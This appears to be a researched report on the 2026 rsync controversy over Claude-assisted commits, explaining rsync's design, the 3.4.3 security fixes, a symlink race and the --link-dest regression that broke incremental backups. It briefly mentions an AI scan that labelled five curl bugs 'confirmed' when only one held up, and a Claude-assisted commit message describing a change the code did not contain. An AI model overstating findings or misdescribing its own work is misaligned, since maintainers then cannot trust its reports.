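# The 2026 dispute over AI-written code in rsync

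## What rsync is and how the dispute began

rsync is a free program for copying files, either within one computer or from one computer to another, and many backup systems depend on it. On 20 May 2026 its developers published a security release, version 3.4.3, that stopped some of those backups from working. Users who went looking for the reason found that the maintainer, Andrew Tridgell, had credited dozens of recent changes jointly to himself and to Claude, an AI model made by the company Anthropic. Hundreds of people were soon arguing about whether AI had damaged a program they had long trusted. Tridgell answered them in early June, and a few days later an independent analysis compared the bug rates of the Claude-assisted releases with those of earlier ones.

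### How rsync copies and backs up files

Rsync is a file-copying tool that, according to its manual, is widely used for backups and for mirroring, which means keeping a second copy of a directory in step with the first. Its advantage over an ordinary copy command is that it avoids unnecessary copying. Before transferring a file, rsync compares the file's size and last modification time on both sides, which the manual calls a "quick check". If both match, rsync doesn't copy the contents.

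When a file has changed, rsync tries to send only the changed parts. This is hard because the old version is on one machine and the new version is on another. *The rsync algorithm*, a 1996 paper by Tridgell and Mackerras, who both worked at the Australian National University at the time, presented a solution. The receiving machine divides its old copy into blocks and computes two checksums for each block, one quick and rough, the other slower and more reliable. (A checksum is a short number computed from a piece of data, so that different data will almost always give different numbers.) It sends these checksums to the sending machine, which goes through the new file byte by byte, looking for stretches whose rough checksum matches that of a block, and confirms each match with the reliable one. The sending machine then sends a reference to the block for each matching stretch and the full data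 for everything else. If someone adds a paragraph to the top of a very long document, rsync therefore sends only about a paragraph of data.

The two machines can connect through an ordinary remote login such as ssh, or one can run rsync as a daemon, a server that waits for connections and offers named directory trees called modules. Several of the 2026 security fixes concern daemons.

For backups there is a further saving. Suppose that Ana made a full backup of her home directory on Sunday, in a directory called `/backup/sunday`. On Monday night she runs:

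```
rsync -a --compare-dest=../sunday /home/ana/ /backup/monday/
```

The `monday` directory starts out empty, so an ordinary copy would fill it with all of Ana's files. The `--compare-dest` option names a comparison directory, an earlier backup for rsync to check first. Here the path `../sunday` means "the directory called `sunday` next to the destination". If rsync finds an unchanged copy of a file in Sunday's backup, it skips that file. If Ana owns 100 gigabytes of files and edited forty documents on Monday, `monday` ends up holding only those forty documents, which makes it an incremental backup. On Tuesday she can name both earlier directories, with two `--compare-dest` options, and store only what has changed since Monday night.

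Two related options handle unchanged files differently. `--copy-dest` copies them into the new backup from the earlier one. `--link-dest` creates hard links, which are extra names for data already on the disk, so each day's directory looks like a complete backup but the unchanged files take up almost no extra space. All three options work only if rsync can open the earlier directory. If that directory is missing, rsync treats every file as new, and Monday's small increment becomes a second full backup.

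Many people who rely on rsync have never typed an rsync command. Carl Heaton (2026) points out in *The tool in your backups nobody patches* that it often comes inside a backup appliance, network storage box or hosting package, where it copies files without the owner having chosen it. Other backup programs use it too. When news of the trouble reached the forum of EndeavourOS, a version of Linux, people in the thread *PSA* immediately discussed whether Timeshift, a backup tool that relies on rsync, might also be broken.

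### Who maintains it

Tridgell was well known among programmers long before the dispute. Gareth Dwyer writes in *Go Hug an Open Source Maintainer (and is Rsync Slop Now?)* that Tridgell co-created rsync and created Samba, the software that lets Linux and Unix machines share files with Windows ones. Dwyer also lists his 2005 Free Software Foundation award for the advancement of free software and his Medal of the Order of Australia.

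Tridgell handed the project to Wayne Davison around 2002, and Davison ran it for more than twenty years. Tridgell took over again in April 2024. In *Rsync 3.3.0 released* (2024), Davison explained that events in his life had been taking up his time, and that Tridgell had agreed to return with Paul Mackerras, the co-author of the 1996 paper. He said the new team would work more on maintenance than on new features.

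That last remark matched what users already expected. By 2024 the project rarely released new versions (3.3.0 came almost eighteen months after 3.2.7), and Dwyer reports a general feeling that rsync was basically "done". A burst of changes was therefore bound to attract notice, whoever wrote them.

### Commits, releases and regressions

Programmers record each change to rsync's source code as a commit, which carries its author's name and a short message explaining what the change is for. The code and its history are public on GitHub, a website for hosting software projects, so anyone can read a commit the day Tridgell publishes it there. Most users get the changes only later, in a release, which is a numbered version that bundles all the commits since the previous one. It usually reaches them through their operating system's routine updates.

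A regression is something that worked in an earlier release and fails in a later one. rsync had regressions before Claude visibly contributed to it. The project published version 3.4.0 on 14 January 2025 to close a set of security holes, and had to publish 3.4.1 the next day. The change log describes 3.4.1 as "a fix for regressions introduced in 3.4.0". The fixes included one for the option that preserves hard links and one for systems on which 3.4.0 would not build.

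A commit message can end with a line crediting a co-author, and many of Tridgell's recent commits end with "Co-Authored-By: Claude". GitHub displays both names, so visitors to the project's page saw entries like "tridge and claude committed 2 weeks ago", which a user pasted into the FreeBSD forum thread *RIP rsync [AI Slop]*. (Tridge is Tridgell's nickname.) In this report, a Claude-assisted commit is one whose message names Claude as co-author.

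Critics accused Tridgell of vibe coding, which means accepting AI-written code without reading or understanding it. Tridgell rejected the charge, writing that he was being cautious, "or as cautious as I can be" for somebody who would prefer to be sailing. *Did Claude Increase Bugs in rsync?* (2026), the June analysis, reproduces the passage.

### From 3.4.0 to 3.4.4

The release dates below come from the rsync website.

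- 14 and 15 January 2025: the project releases 3.4.0 and, a day later, 3.4.1. Neither contains a Claude-assisted commit.
- 28 March 2026: DeVault (2026), in *tar*, offers readers a "slop-free alternative to rsync". ("Slop" is a term of abuse for AI-generated material.) Drew DeVault, a programmer, shows how to send files to another machine with the older program tar, and concedes that tar cannot identify and skip files that are already up to date.
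- 28 April 2026: the project releases 3.4.2, the first new version in fifteen months and the first with Claude-assisted commits in it. It consists largely of bug fixes.
- 20 May 2026: the project releases 3.4.3, which closes six security holes. Each has its own CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities.
- Between 20 and 30 May 2026: Jeremiah Fieldhaven writes on Mastodon, a social network, that the update has broken a backup system, and points to "36 commits by 'tridge and claude'".
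- 30 May 2026: somebody opens an issue on rsync's GitHub page, the place for reporting bugs, under the title "Please Do Not Vibe Fuck Up This Software". It consists of a screenshot of Fieldhaven's post. The argument spreads to Hacker News and Lobsters, two discussion sites for programmers.
- By 3 June 2026: Tridgell replies in a blog post, which OSnews' *Rsync opens the slopgates, regressions and bugs ensue* (2026) quotes and attacks. A flood of security reports, Tridgell explains, had convinced him that rsync needed much stronger defences, and he had turned to several AI tools for help with the work. He has "absolutely no regrets" about it.
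- About 5 June 2026: *Did Claude Increase Bugs in rsync?* appears, with bug rates for releases going back to version 2.4.6.
- 8 June 2026: the project releases 3.4.4, which repairs regressions from 3.4.3 and adds no new features. The announcement blames the faults on tests that covered too little, and on the difficulty of giving a security release a wide public trial before publication.

Version 3.5.0 followed on 13 August, and Linuxiac's *Rsync 3.5.1 Fixes Path Regressions, Adds Protocol 33* (2026) reported the next release on 21 September.

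DeVault posted on 28 March, a month before 3.4.2, when no published version of rsync contained a Claude-assisted commit. He names no fault in the program and says only that rsync is "apparently" slop now. So at least some of the hostility predated the broken backups and was about how Tridgell was working rather than anything that had gone wrong for users. Fieldhaven then reported a concrete failure.

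The pace had changed as well. After fifteen months without a release, users got three in six weeks.

### What the Claude label can tell

People have misreported Fieldhaven's short post, which fooker quotes in *Developer discovers rsync 3.4.3 update broke backups*. After Fieldhaven's systems updated to 3.4.3, a backup job with several `--compare-dest` options failed on anything but a full backup. "Revert to 3.4.1 and it works," Fieldhaven wrote, and then gave the number of commits by "tridge and claude" since 3.4.1. But fooker also attached a summary with the false claim that *all* the commits since 3.4.1 carried both names, a claim Fieldhaven did not make.

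The June analysis went through the commits release by release and counted those that credit Claude:

| Release | Commits | Naming Claude | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4.2 | 50 | 9 | 18% |
| 3.4.3 | 34 | 28 | 82% |
| Together | 84 | 37 | 44% |

Fieldhaven's count of 36 and the analysis's count of 37 are as close as two separate counts are likely to get. The post left out the other 47 commits and the sharp difference between the two releases. Claude's name is on fewer than one in five commits in 3.4.2 and more than four in five in 3.4.3, the release that caused the trouble.

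A line crediting Claude in a commit means that Claude had some part in the change, but doesn't show how large a part. Claude may have drafted all of it, or a test to go with it, or little more than the commit message. The credit is the same for a one-line correction as for a thousand-line rewrite. It also doesn't show how closely Tridgell read the code before accepting it, and the charge of vibe coding depends on that. A commit without the credit may still have involved AI, since a programmer can use an AI tool without crediting it, and Tridgell says he used several.

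Line counts are not much more informative than commit counts. OSnews put the recent changes at 16,000 lines added and 6,000 removed within a few weeks, in a program of about 65,000 lines, and called them almost exclusively AI-generated. That is a lot of change for a program that people considered finished. But the work in those weeks included replacing rsync's 45 test scripts with 95 new ones, as Dwyer notes, and test scripts do not run when somebody makes a backup.

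Fieldhaven's backup failed under 3.4.3 and worked again under 3.4.1, which is good evidence of a regression somewhere in the 84 commits between them. Many of the commits in 3.4.3 name Claude, so it was reasonable to suspect one of those. But assigning blame required finding the commit that broke the backups and learning why Tridgell had made it. According to the rsync change log, the immediate cause of at least one kind of failure with comparison directories was a security check on file paths that rejected directories users were entitled to name.

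## The security reports that prompted the changes

Tridgell had been tightening rsync's path checks because people kept finding ways round them, and by the spring of 2026 they were also sending him reports of many other security holes. He described this flood of reports in his blog post, writing that many were AI-generated but praising some for their "very careful and high quality manual analysis". The Linux news site LWN included this praise when it quoted the post in *Tridgell: rsync and outrage* (2026), but OSnews mentioned only the AI-generated reports.

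Tridgell took on more than fixing the reported holes. He wanted more thorough tests, measurements of how much of the code they cover, and automatic test runs on more operating systems. He wanted to hunt for holes himself, "so I find at least some of them before other people!" He also wanted defence in depth, meaning extra barriers that still protect users when the first one fails. Patching only what others reported would have changed far less code, so part of the burst of activity that alarmed users was his choice. It was a reasonable choice if the flood of reports was as bad as he thought.

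He gave no figures for it. Other maintainers did.

### What other maintainers saw

Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel maintainer, said that AI-generated security reports had suddenly improved. Months earlier, they had been so obviously wrong that the kernel developers found them "kind of funny". Then, about a month before he spoke, "the world switched", and open source projects everywhere began to receive correct reports that people had made with AI. The programmer Simon Willison quoted these remarks on his blog on 3 April, but gave only a short extract of the conversation (Willison, 2026).

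Daniel Stenberg, founder of the file-transfer program curl, dates the change to about the same time, March 2026. Curl is a good comparison for rsync because it is also decades old, written in C and very widely installed. Stenberg had complained for years about worthless AI reports. In *"ignore the slop"* (2026) he writes that they have practically stopped, and that he now has a harder problem, "high volume, high quality". Curl was getting more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. AI had played some part in all of the hundreds of reports from the preceding few months. Halfway through one release cycle, his team had already confirmed twelve vulnerabilities, a record for the project.

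Most of these were not dangerous. Stenberg says that every curl vulnerability of the last few years has been rated low or medium severity. But someone still has to check each report, and he says that AI tools, like human reporters, are poor at telling an ordinary bug from a security hole. In May 2026 he received the results of a scan of curl by Mythos, an Anthropic model, which listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team spent some hours checking them and agreed that one was a vulnerability.

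On Hacker News, after logicprog quoted Tridgell's explanation and another user doubted it, a user called rsc gave figures for the Go programming language. By rsc's count, the security issues fixed in Go's monthly releases add up to 14 for 2024, 25 for 2025 and 37 for the first half of 2026. According to rsc, security reports had grown much faster than real vulnerabilities. About 16% of all the reports Go received in the 75 months up to early April 2026 came in the last 30 days, roughly twelve times the monthly average.

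Eufrat suspected that Tridgell had believed too much of Anthropic's marketing about Mythos. That is a fair suspicion about a company that sells AI, but it doesn't explain the extra reports. In response, rsc said they had almost nothing to do with Mythos, because models that anyone could use were already finding real problems.

This evidence makes Tridgell's account very believable, though it doesn't include a count of the reports about rsync. The credits in rsync's change log support his account a little further. Version 3.4.2 fixed faults reported by John Walker of ZeroPath, Calum Hutton of Rapid7 and Will Sergeant, and version 3.4.3 fixed one reported by Aisle Research. ZeroPath and Aisle are both on Stenberg's list of AI-powered tools that had scanned curl. The credits don't record how the faults were found, however, so they can't be used to work out what share of the reports came from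 AI. The flood of reports also began more slowly than Kroah-Hartman's remark might suggest, since Tridgell fixed Hutton's bug in August 2025 and Sergeant's that December.

Some of the reported bugs may not have been security holes. In April 2026 somebody pointed out on a public mailing list that rsync passed the wrong count to a sorting routine when it received extended attributes, which are extra information that some systems attach to files. Tridgell corrected two lines. In the commit message, which Debian (2026) reproduces in an update to its rsync package, he wrote that the bug was not exploitable because rsync starts a separate process for each connection, so an attacker who crashes one only cuts off their own connection. But according to the public catalogue entry, which appears on Debian's page *CVE-2026-41035*, the bug is a use-after-free, in which a program goes on using memory it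 has given up, and many common Linux configurations are vulnerable if the user has asked rsync to copy extended attributes. Tridgell's argument is sound for a crash, but a use-after-free sometimes allows an attacker to do something worse.

### The six holes closed in 3.4.3

In *rsync 3.4.3 released*, Tridgell (2026) announced fixes for six vulnerabilities. The severity scores below are out of 10. The first score uses a newer version of the scoring system, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others.

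| CVE | Severity | What could go wrong | Reported by | Settings needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026-29518 | 7.3, high | A local user reads or overwrites files outside a daemon's module | Batuhan Sancak (Nullx3D), Damien Neil, Michael Stapelberg | `use chroot = no` |
| 2026-43617 | 4.8, medium | A daemon admits computers that its owner has banned by name | MegaManSec | `daemon chroot`, with the files for looking up names missing |
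| 2026-43618 | 8.1, high | A logged-in user reads parts of the daemon's memory, possibly including passwords | Omar Elsayed | None; needs compression, which is normally on |
| 2026-43619 | 6.3, medium | As in the first row, through eleven other file operations | Andrew Tridgell | `use chroot = no` |
| 2026-43620 | 6.5, medium | A malicious server crashes any client that copies files from it | Pratham Gupta | None |
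| 2026-45232 | 3.1, low | A malicious proxy makes rsync write one byte in the wrong place | Aisle Research, via Michal Ruprich | A proxy, set with `RSYNC_PROXY` |

Only two of the six vulnerabilities threatened people who used rsync in an ordinary way. In the more serious one, CVE-2026-43618, the receiver kept a running count in a 32-bit number while decompressing data but never checked whether the count had grown too large to fit. A malicious sender could make the count overflow and, with some care, get rsync to send back parts of its memory. Anyone who couldn't upgrade at once could prevent this by turning off compression on the daemon.

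The other, CVE-2026-43620, was left over from an earlier fix. When Tridgell fixed Hutton's bug in August 2025, he added a check to the function that sends files but not to an almost identical block of code in the function that receives them. Debian reproduces the August commit in its security update. The commit has no line crediting Claude, which suggests that the incomplete fix was written without AI.

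### The symlink race

The two vulnerabilities that can be exploited only with `use chroot = no` are the same underlying problem. They affect relatively few users, but fixing them took far more new code than fixing the rest.

A symbolic link, or symlink, is a file that points to another file or directory. If `notes` is a symlink to `/etc`, a program that opens `notes/shadow` gets `/etc/shadow`, where Linux keeps its users' scrambled passwords. A daemon must not let people use symlinks to reach files outside the module it offers. The safest way to prevent this is chroot, an operating system feature that makes the module's directory look like the whole disk, so that no path leads out of it. When an administrator turns chroot off, rsync has to check paths itself.

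Suppose a server runs rsync as a daemon with full administrator rights and chroot off, and offers a module stored at `/srv/projects`. Ben has an ordinary account on the server and may write to the module.

1. Ben creates a real directory called `notes` in the module, puts a harmless file called `shadow` in it, and asks the daemon to send him `notes/shadow`.
2. rsync checks the path. `notes` is an ordinary directory inside the module, so the request is fine.
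3. Before rsync opens the file, Ben renames `notes` and puts a symlink to `/etc` in its place.
4. rsync opens `notes/shadow`, follows the link, and sends Ben the passwords.

Ben has only a tiny fraction of a second for step 3, but he can try as often as he likes. The same trick during an upload could let him overwrite files outside the module. On the day 3.4.3 came out, MITRE's *CVE-2026-29518*, the official record of the vulnerability, listed no known exploitation.

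Tridgell describes `use chroot = no` as a non-default setting, which is true for a daemon with administrator rights. But according to an older entry in rsync's change log, the setting now defaults to "unset", and a daemon that lacks the rights to use chroot runs without it. Some administrators may therefore have been running exposed daemons without having turned chroot off. An attacker would have gained less from these daemons, since they can open fewer files.

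In *How my minimal, memory-safe Go rsync steers clear of vulnerabilities* (2026), Michael Stapelberg, a programmer who has written his own version of rsync in Go, says that Damien Neil, a member of Go's security team, noticed this hole while reading a draft of the post. Version 3.4.0 had already fixed a simpler form of the race, in which the attacker swaps the file itself for a symlink. It did this by opening the file with `O_NOFOLLOW`, a flag that makes the operating system refuse a symlink. Stapelberg had copied the fix into his own program. Neil pointed out that `O_NOFOLLOW` applies only to the last part of a path, so it protects `shadow` but not `notes`.

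They reported the hole to the rsync project in April 2025, almost a year before Kroah-Hartman and Stenberg say AI reports suddenly became good. In December Stapelberg learned that someone else had found it independently. The public heard about it on 20 May 2026. The flood of reports helps to explain why Tridgell was changing so much at once, but rsync would have needed this repair anyway.

Tridgell then looked for the same weakness elsewhere and found it in all eleven of the other operations that rsync performs on a file by name, such as changing permissions, renaming, deleting and creating directories. This became CVE-2026-43619. The repair grew because each operation needed a safe replacement.

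Debian prefers to add individual fixes to the version its users already have, so it added 35 patches to rsync 3.4.1. The seven that deal with the race total about 3,700 lines, including tests and the surrounding text included in patch files. The patches for the three other vulnerabilities in Debian's update that were unrelated to symlinks total about 640 lines. Most of the commits in 3.4.3 name Claude, so it very probably contributed to much of this work.

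Most of the new code in the security release protected a minority of users by changing how rsync opens files. A mistake in that code could affect people who had never run a daemon.

### How rsync stays inside a directory

The main defence is a function called `secure_relative_open()`, which Tridgell wrote for 3.4.0 to stop a different attack. In that attack, a malicious server could get a client to treat any file on the client's disk as the old version of the file it was receiving. The server could then work out the file's contents one byte at a time by sending checksums for its guesses and watching whether the client requested a resend.

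A patch for AlmaLinux, another version of Linux, reproduces the original code (AlmaLinux's *Resolves: RHEL-173468*). That code comes from two commits that Tridgell made two minutes apart on 23 November 2024, neither of which credits Claude. Given the path `photos/june/beach.jpg`, the function opens `photos`, then opens `june` from inside `photos`, and then opens `beach.jpg` from inside `june`, instead of asking the operating system for the file in one step. It uses `O_NOFOLLOW` each time, so a symlink anywhere in the path stops it. Rsync also keeps hold of each directory it opens, so an attacker gains nothing by swapping the name a moment later.

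That is what a daemon without chroot needs. But Tridgell explains in the 3.4.3 announcement that rsync 3.4.0 didn't use the function in that case. Version 3.4.3 enabled it there and on the sending side.

By then Tridgell had also changed how the function works, because its rule of refusing every symlink had been breaking people's transfers since January 2025. He adopted a better rule, which refuses paths that lead outside a starting directory. Linux has supported this since version 5.6 through `openat2`, a newer way of opening files. A program gives it the directory and an instruction called `RESOLVE_BENEATH`, and the operating system enforces the limit as it follows the path, links included. Recent versions of FreeBSD and macOS have an equivalent.

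### Issue #715: the fix that broke legitimate links

Many people deliberately keep symlinks in their backups. Suppose Ana's backup directory contains a directory called `photos-2026` and a symlink called `photos` that points to it. She runs rsync with the `-K` option, which lets it write through such a link.

With rsync 3.4.0, Ana's first backup works because there is no old copy to open. Then she adds a caption to a large photo album and runs the backup again. rsync sends only the changed part, so the receiving side has to take the rest from the old copy. But the old copy is behind a symlink, and `secure_relative_open()` won't open it. The receiving side can't rebuild the album correctly, so the checksum doesn't match and rsync reports "failed verification -- update discarded". Ana's backup still has last week's album, and she can't update it.

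Small files with completely new contents would have transferred without trouble because rsync sends them whole, so a quick test could easily have missed the bug. Users reported it as issue #715 on rsync's GitHub page.

The commits that caused this problem date from 2024 and don't mention Claude, so Claude can't be blamed for it. The fault was in the function's design, which blocked legitimate links because it didn't distinguish them from an attacker's.

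A Claude-assisted commit repaired the regression, which had been in rsync for fifteen months. Debian's copy of the commit, which Tridgell dated 30 April 2026, ends with the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude Opus 4.7 (1M context)", as does the AlmaLinux patch. The commit added `openat2` so that rsync on a recent Linux system could follow Ana's link while still refusing one that leads out of the directory.

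This commit adds 304 lines, of which 247 are a new test. According to the commit message, the test came from a proposal by Samuel Henrique, who maintains the rsync package at Debian. The other 57 lines, some of them comments, are in rsync itself. The co-author line doesn't show who wrote most of the commit, so anyone counting lines in Claude-assisted commits would attribute all 304 to Tridgell and Claude, though four-fifths came from Henrique.

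A comment at the top of the copied test describes a fix that splits each path into two parts, follows links in the first and refuses them in the second. The commit contains no such fix, so the comment presumably describes the one Henrique proposed. The comment is harmless, but a careful reader would probably have changed it.

Still, people had looked at this code. The commit message clearly explains the old mistake. It also records a manual check that the new method blocks four ways of escaping from a directory, and a full run of the test suite in which all 47 tests passed. Henrique trusted the code enough to put it into an update for Debian's stable release about fourteen hours later, three weeks before 3.4.3 came out.

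One decision in the commit turned out badly. To build rsync with `openat2`, a Linux system needs a particular file describing it, which some older systems don't have. The commit message says it is acceptable for rsync to fail to build there, because an obvious failure is better than quietly leaving out the protection, and that the problem hardly matters in practice. But people do build new versions of rsync on old systems, and rsync's change log lists four bug reports that Tridgell closed in 3.4.4 by making the build check for `openat2` first. Those systems could have used the old method of opening files all along, since it was still in the code.

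The repair did not cover Solaris, OpenBSD, NetBSD or Cygwin (a Unix-like environment for Windows), which have no "stay below this directory" instruction. Rsync 3.4.3 kept the old method on those systems, and links like Ana's continued to fail there until version 3.5.0, which also closed 33 other security holes.

Another restriction, which stayed in place on every system, is that `secure_relative_open()` refuses any path that uses `..` to go up a level. This rule was already in 3.4.1, before the first Claude-assisted release. Backup users routinely write such paths, as Ana did when she named Sunday's backup with `../sunday`. The rule led to issue #915 after 3.4.3 extended the function to more daemons.

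## Why some incremental backups failed

Issue #915 was easy to miss because rsync kept making backups and reported no error. GitHub user fufu65 reported it within ten days of 3.4.3's release, and JetAppsClark soon reported the same fault as issue #928. It affected people who keep numbered or dated backups side by side on a server and use `--link-dest` to share unchanged files between them.

### How rsync lost the earlier backup

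Suppose that Ana now sends her backups to a server that runs rsync as a daemon with `use chroot = no`. The server offers a module called `backups`, stored at `/srv/backups`. Monday's backup is in `ana/01`, and on Tuesday she runs:

```
rsync -a --link-dest=../01 /home/ana/ server::backups/ana/02/
```

Rsync reads the path of a comparison directory from the destination, so `../01` means "go up from `02` to `ana`, then down into `01`". The path never leaves the module. With version 3.4.3 on the server, this is what happens:

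1. The daemon moves into `/srv/backups/ana/02`.
2. Ana's machine sends the list of her files. For `notes.txt`, the daemon looks for an earlier copy at `../01/notes.txt`.
3. To do this safely, it first tries to open the directory `../01` with `secure_relative_open()`, the function that protects against symlink races. The function rejects the path because it contains `..`, without checking where it leads.
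4. The daemon treats this as if Monday's copy didn't exist, and asks Ana's machine for the whole of `notes.txt`.
5. The same thing happens with every other file.

Version 3.4.1 would have found Monday's copy and made a hard link to it, using almost no space. With 3.4.3, Ana's 100 gigabytes go over the network again every night, and a two-terabyte disk that could have held months of backups is full after twenty nights. Each backup is complete and correct, so even a test restore would not reveal the problem.

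The new check restricted users to the destination directory when it should have restricted them to the module, which is much larger. Allowing `..` again wouldn't have helped on a modern Linux system, because rsync also had the operating system block any path outside the destination directory, including `../01`.

Ana's arrangement is common. In *--fuzzy --fuzzy does not work with daemon*, a bug report about a different option, Rubson (2016) gave a command that backs up to a directory named after the day, with `--link-dest="../2016-12-28/"` pointing to the previous day's directory.

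### Pull request #930 and the missing condition

The best explanation of the bug came from Sean Edwards, a programmer who had never contributed to rsync. On 30 May, Edwards opened pull request 930, *Fix --link-dest=../sibling regression from symlink-race hardening (#915)* (seanedwards, 2026), a proposed change for a maintainer to accept or reject. Edwards had written it with Claude.

The first version of Edwards's fix worked only for daemons with chroot off, the case in the original report. Edwards explained that coding agents often fix a problem only as it was reported. Edwards therefore kept testing and found that the changes in rsync 3.4.3 had broken other transfers too.

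On the receiving side, one part of rsync decides which files it needs and another part rebuilds them. The first part used the strict check only on daemons with chroot off, where symlink races are a danger. The second part used it everywhere. Suppose that Ana backs up over ssh instead, with no daemon involved, and has edited a large photo album since Monday:

- The deciding part finds Monday's album at `../01` without trouble and sends its checksums to Ana's laptop.
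- The laptop sends only the parts of the album that have changed.
- The rebuilding part needs Monday's album for the rest, but `secure_relative_open()` rejects the path.

Unchanged files still become hard links, as they should. The transfer goes wrong only for changed files, which are the ones Ana most needs to back up.

Edwards reproduced this failure on a daemon with `use chroot = yes`, the default. The test for it in the patch, Edwards's *link-dest* (2026), uses two files of 200,001 characters that differ only in the last character, so that rsync has plenty of unchanged data to reuse. Edwards also lists transfers over ssh and copies within one computer, when rsync sends only the changed parts of a file. Rsync does this by default over ssh, but within one computer the user has to request it with `--no-whole-file`.

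According to Edwards, such a transfer stops with the message "got a block match with no basis file". People running the released 3.4.3 probably did not see this message, because Tridgell (2026) added it in a Claude-assisted commit dated 24 May, four days after the release. His description of the older code suggests that the file would have failed its final checksum, as Ana's album did in issue #715, and that rsync would have thrown the new version away.

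zv-io, who maintains rsync for a version of Linux, was unhappy with the pull request. It grew while zv-io was reading it, and 500 lines of Claude's output are hard for a busy maintainer to review. zv-io wanted an analysis that named the commit responsible and proposed a minimal fix. Edwards replied that the work had taken "a bit of computer time over my morning coffee", and that there would have been no contribution without Claude.

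The complaint about the patch's size was fair, but the line count overstates the problem, since 330 of the 472 added lines are tests and many of the others are comments. The patch's diagnosis was right, and Tridgell adopted it in his own repair.

### The repair in 3.4.4

On 3 June Tridgell told seanedwards that he had "a bit different fix pending". He merged it the same day and closed #930.

After the repair, the rebuilding part of rsync uses the strict check only on daemons with chroot off. On those daemons, rsync now follows a path containing `..` from the top of the module. For Ana's file, it joins the destination's place in the module to the path she gave, producing `ana/02/../01/notes.txt`. The operating system then follows this path from `/srv/backups`, with a rule against going any higher. The path goes down to `02`, up to `ana` and down to `01`, so the operating system allows it.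 If Ben tried `../../../etc`, the path would climb out of `/srv/backups` and the operating system would refuse it.

Tridgell's version is very close to Edwards's. Several lines of code are identical, and the commit message refers to #930. Unlike Edwards's patch, Tridgell's also fixes the bug for a module that covers the server's entire disk. Edwards's patch credits Claude Opus 4.8, but Tridgell's commit does not mention Claude in its credits. Anyone who counts AI-assisted commits by their credits would therefore class the repair as done without AI, even though much of it follows code that Claude helped to write.

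The change for transfers without a daemon removes a protection for clients, and this drawback isn't discussed in either commit message. Tridgell had originally added `secure_relative_open()` to protect clients from malicious servers, but in 3.4.4 a client again opens the old copy of a file without it.

The fix also depends on the operating system's "stay below this directory" instruction. On systems that lack it, including Linux before version 5.6, a 3.4.4 daemon with chroot off still rejects `../01`, because rsync's fallback method can't safely distinguish a harmless `..` from a dangerous one. This is "function traded for safety", according to the rsync change log. Users of those systems can avoid the problem by giving the earlier backup's absolute path, which works everywhere.

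Some people had the bug without installing 3.4.3, because Debian had added the security patches, including the one that rejects `../01`, to its 3.4.1 package. *rsync 3.4.4 released, regression fixes* (Tridgell, 2026) provided sets of patches for 3.2.7 and 3.4.1 for distributors that stay on those versions.

### Which commits caused it

The main cause is a commit by Tridgell dated 5 May 2026. Debian's copy of the commit ends with a line crediting Claude Opus 4.7. The commit adds 1,164 lines across 14 files, mostly safer replacements for operations such as renaming and deleting files.

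The function `secure_relative_open()` takes a starting directory and a path to follow from it. When rsync rebuilt a file from a comparison directory, it passed `../01` as the starting directory and `notes.txt` as the path. Version 3.4.1 checked only the path for `..`, so Ana's backup worked. The commit of 5 May made the function also reject `..` in a relative starting directory. It also made many more file operations use the function, including the search for earlier copies on daemons with chroot off.

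The old code had a real security hole. Suppose Ben can write to a module and creates a symlink in it called `cd`, which points to a private directory elsewhere on the server. If he then runs a backup with `--link-dest=cd`, the old code treats the private files as earlier copies of his own. He could use this to work out what they contain. A test in the commit sets up this attack and checks that it fails.

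Another new test requires the function to reject `../subdir` as a starting directory, so the rejection was deliberate. The mistake was overlooking that backup users have a good reason to write such paths. The `--link-dest` test missed the problem because it sends the backup to the top of the module, where there is no neighbouring directory to name.

According to comments in the tests, a "codex audit" found that the old check missed some forms of `..` and that rsync wasn't protecting comparison directories. Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, was the second AI tool involved.

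The unconditional check was already in the part of rsync that rebuilds files before Debian patched 3.4.1. It came from Tridgell's work in November 2024, which doesn't credit Claude. The check was harmless for people using `../01` until the commit of 5 May extended the ban on `..`, so the failure over ssh needed both pieces of code.

An earlier Claude-assisted commit, dated 31 December 2025, could have prevented that failure if it had done what its message described. According to the message, rsync would open old copies through `secure_relative_open()` when the extra protection for daemons is on, which is roughly the condition Edwards later found missing. But the commit doesn't change that code. It changes only how rsync opens files for writing. The message also calls `secure_relative_open()` a new function, though it was more than a year old. Either Claude or Tridgell could have written this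 description, and anyone who compared it with the code should have noticed the difference.

### Was it an old error from 2007?

One Hacker News commenter argued that people were getting angry about something banal. After "a cursory look", the commenter wrote that a security fix had exposed a coding error that "has been present in the code since 2007". They didn't name a commit or say which regression they meant.

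The claim is wrong for issue #915. The code that rejected Ana's path dates from May 2026, and the older code it relied on dates from November 2024. The commenter may have been looking at another regression in 3.4.3.

By 2007 rsync had solved this problem. In April 2006 Wayne Davison, then the maintainer, explained on the mailing list that rsync could be "overzealous" in cleaning up the options it received and remove the `../` from `--link-dest`. A day later, in *--link-dest and file/dir transfer to remote rsync daemon* (Davison, 2006), he posted a patch that took account of how deep in the module the destination was. According to the rsync release notes, a daemon without chroot removed every leading `../` before the fix and accepted "a safe number" of them afterward. Without the fix, such a daemon would have looked for Ana's earlier backup at `02/01`, where there was nothing.

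### Whether Fieldhaven had this bug

Issue #915 is a plausible cause of the failure Jeremiah Fieldhaven reported on Mastodon, because that failure involved comparison directories and went away when Fieldhaven returned to 3.4.1. Nobody has established that it was the cause, though. The post that fooker quotes doesn't mention a daemon, a chroot setting or the paths Fieldhaven used, and if those paths were absolute, this bug can't be the explanation.

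Fieldhaven wrote that the job failed on anything but a full backup, which also fits the failure over ssh better than the one on daemons with chroot off. On a daemon with chroot off, the job would have appeared to succeed but made a full backup each time. Over ssh, a full backup would have worked, and a later incremental one would have failed as soon as a large file had changed. This is only a guess from one short post, and 3.4.3 had other regressions. Linuxiac's *Rsync 3.4.3 Regressions Trigger Debate Over AI-Assisted Code* links `use chroot = no` to only some of the problems that users reported.

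### Three claims about Claude's part

People who blamed Claude for the broken backups were often making three claims at once: that Claude helped write the change, that Claude caused the error, and that a human author would have avoided it.

Claude helped write the change that made rsync reject `../01`. Tridgell credited Claude in the commit, which modified both the program and its tests.

There isn't enough evidence to say that Claude caused the error, because the commit doesn't record whose idea it was to reject `..` in comparison directories. Claude may have suggested it in response to the Codex audit. Tridgell may equally have asked for it, since it extended a rule already in his own code from 2024. Either way, Tridgell was responsible for accepting it. The failure over ssh is even harder to blame on Claude, because half of its cause was in the 2024 code.

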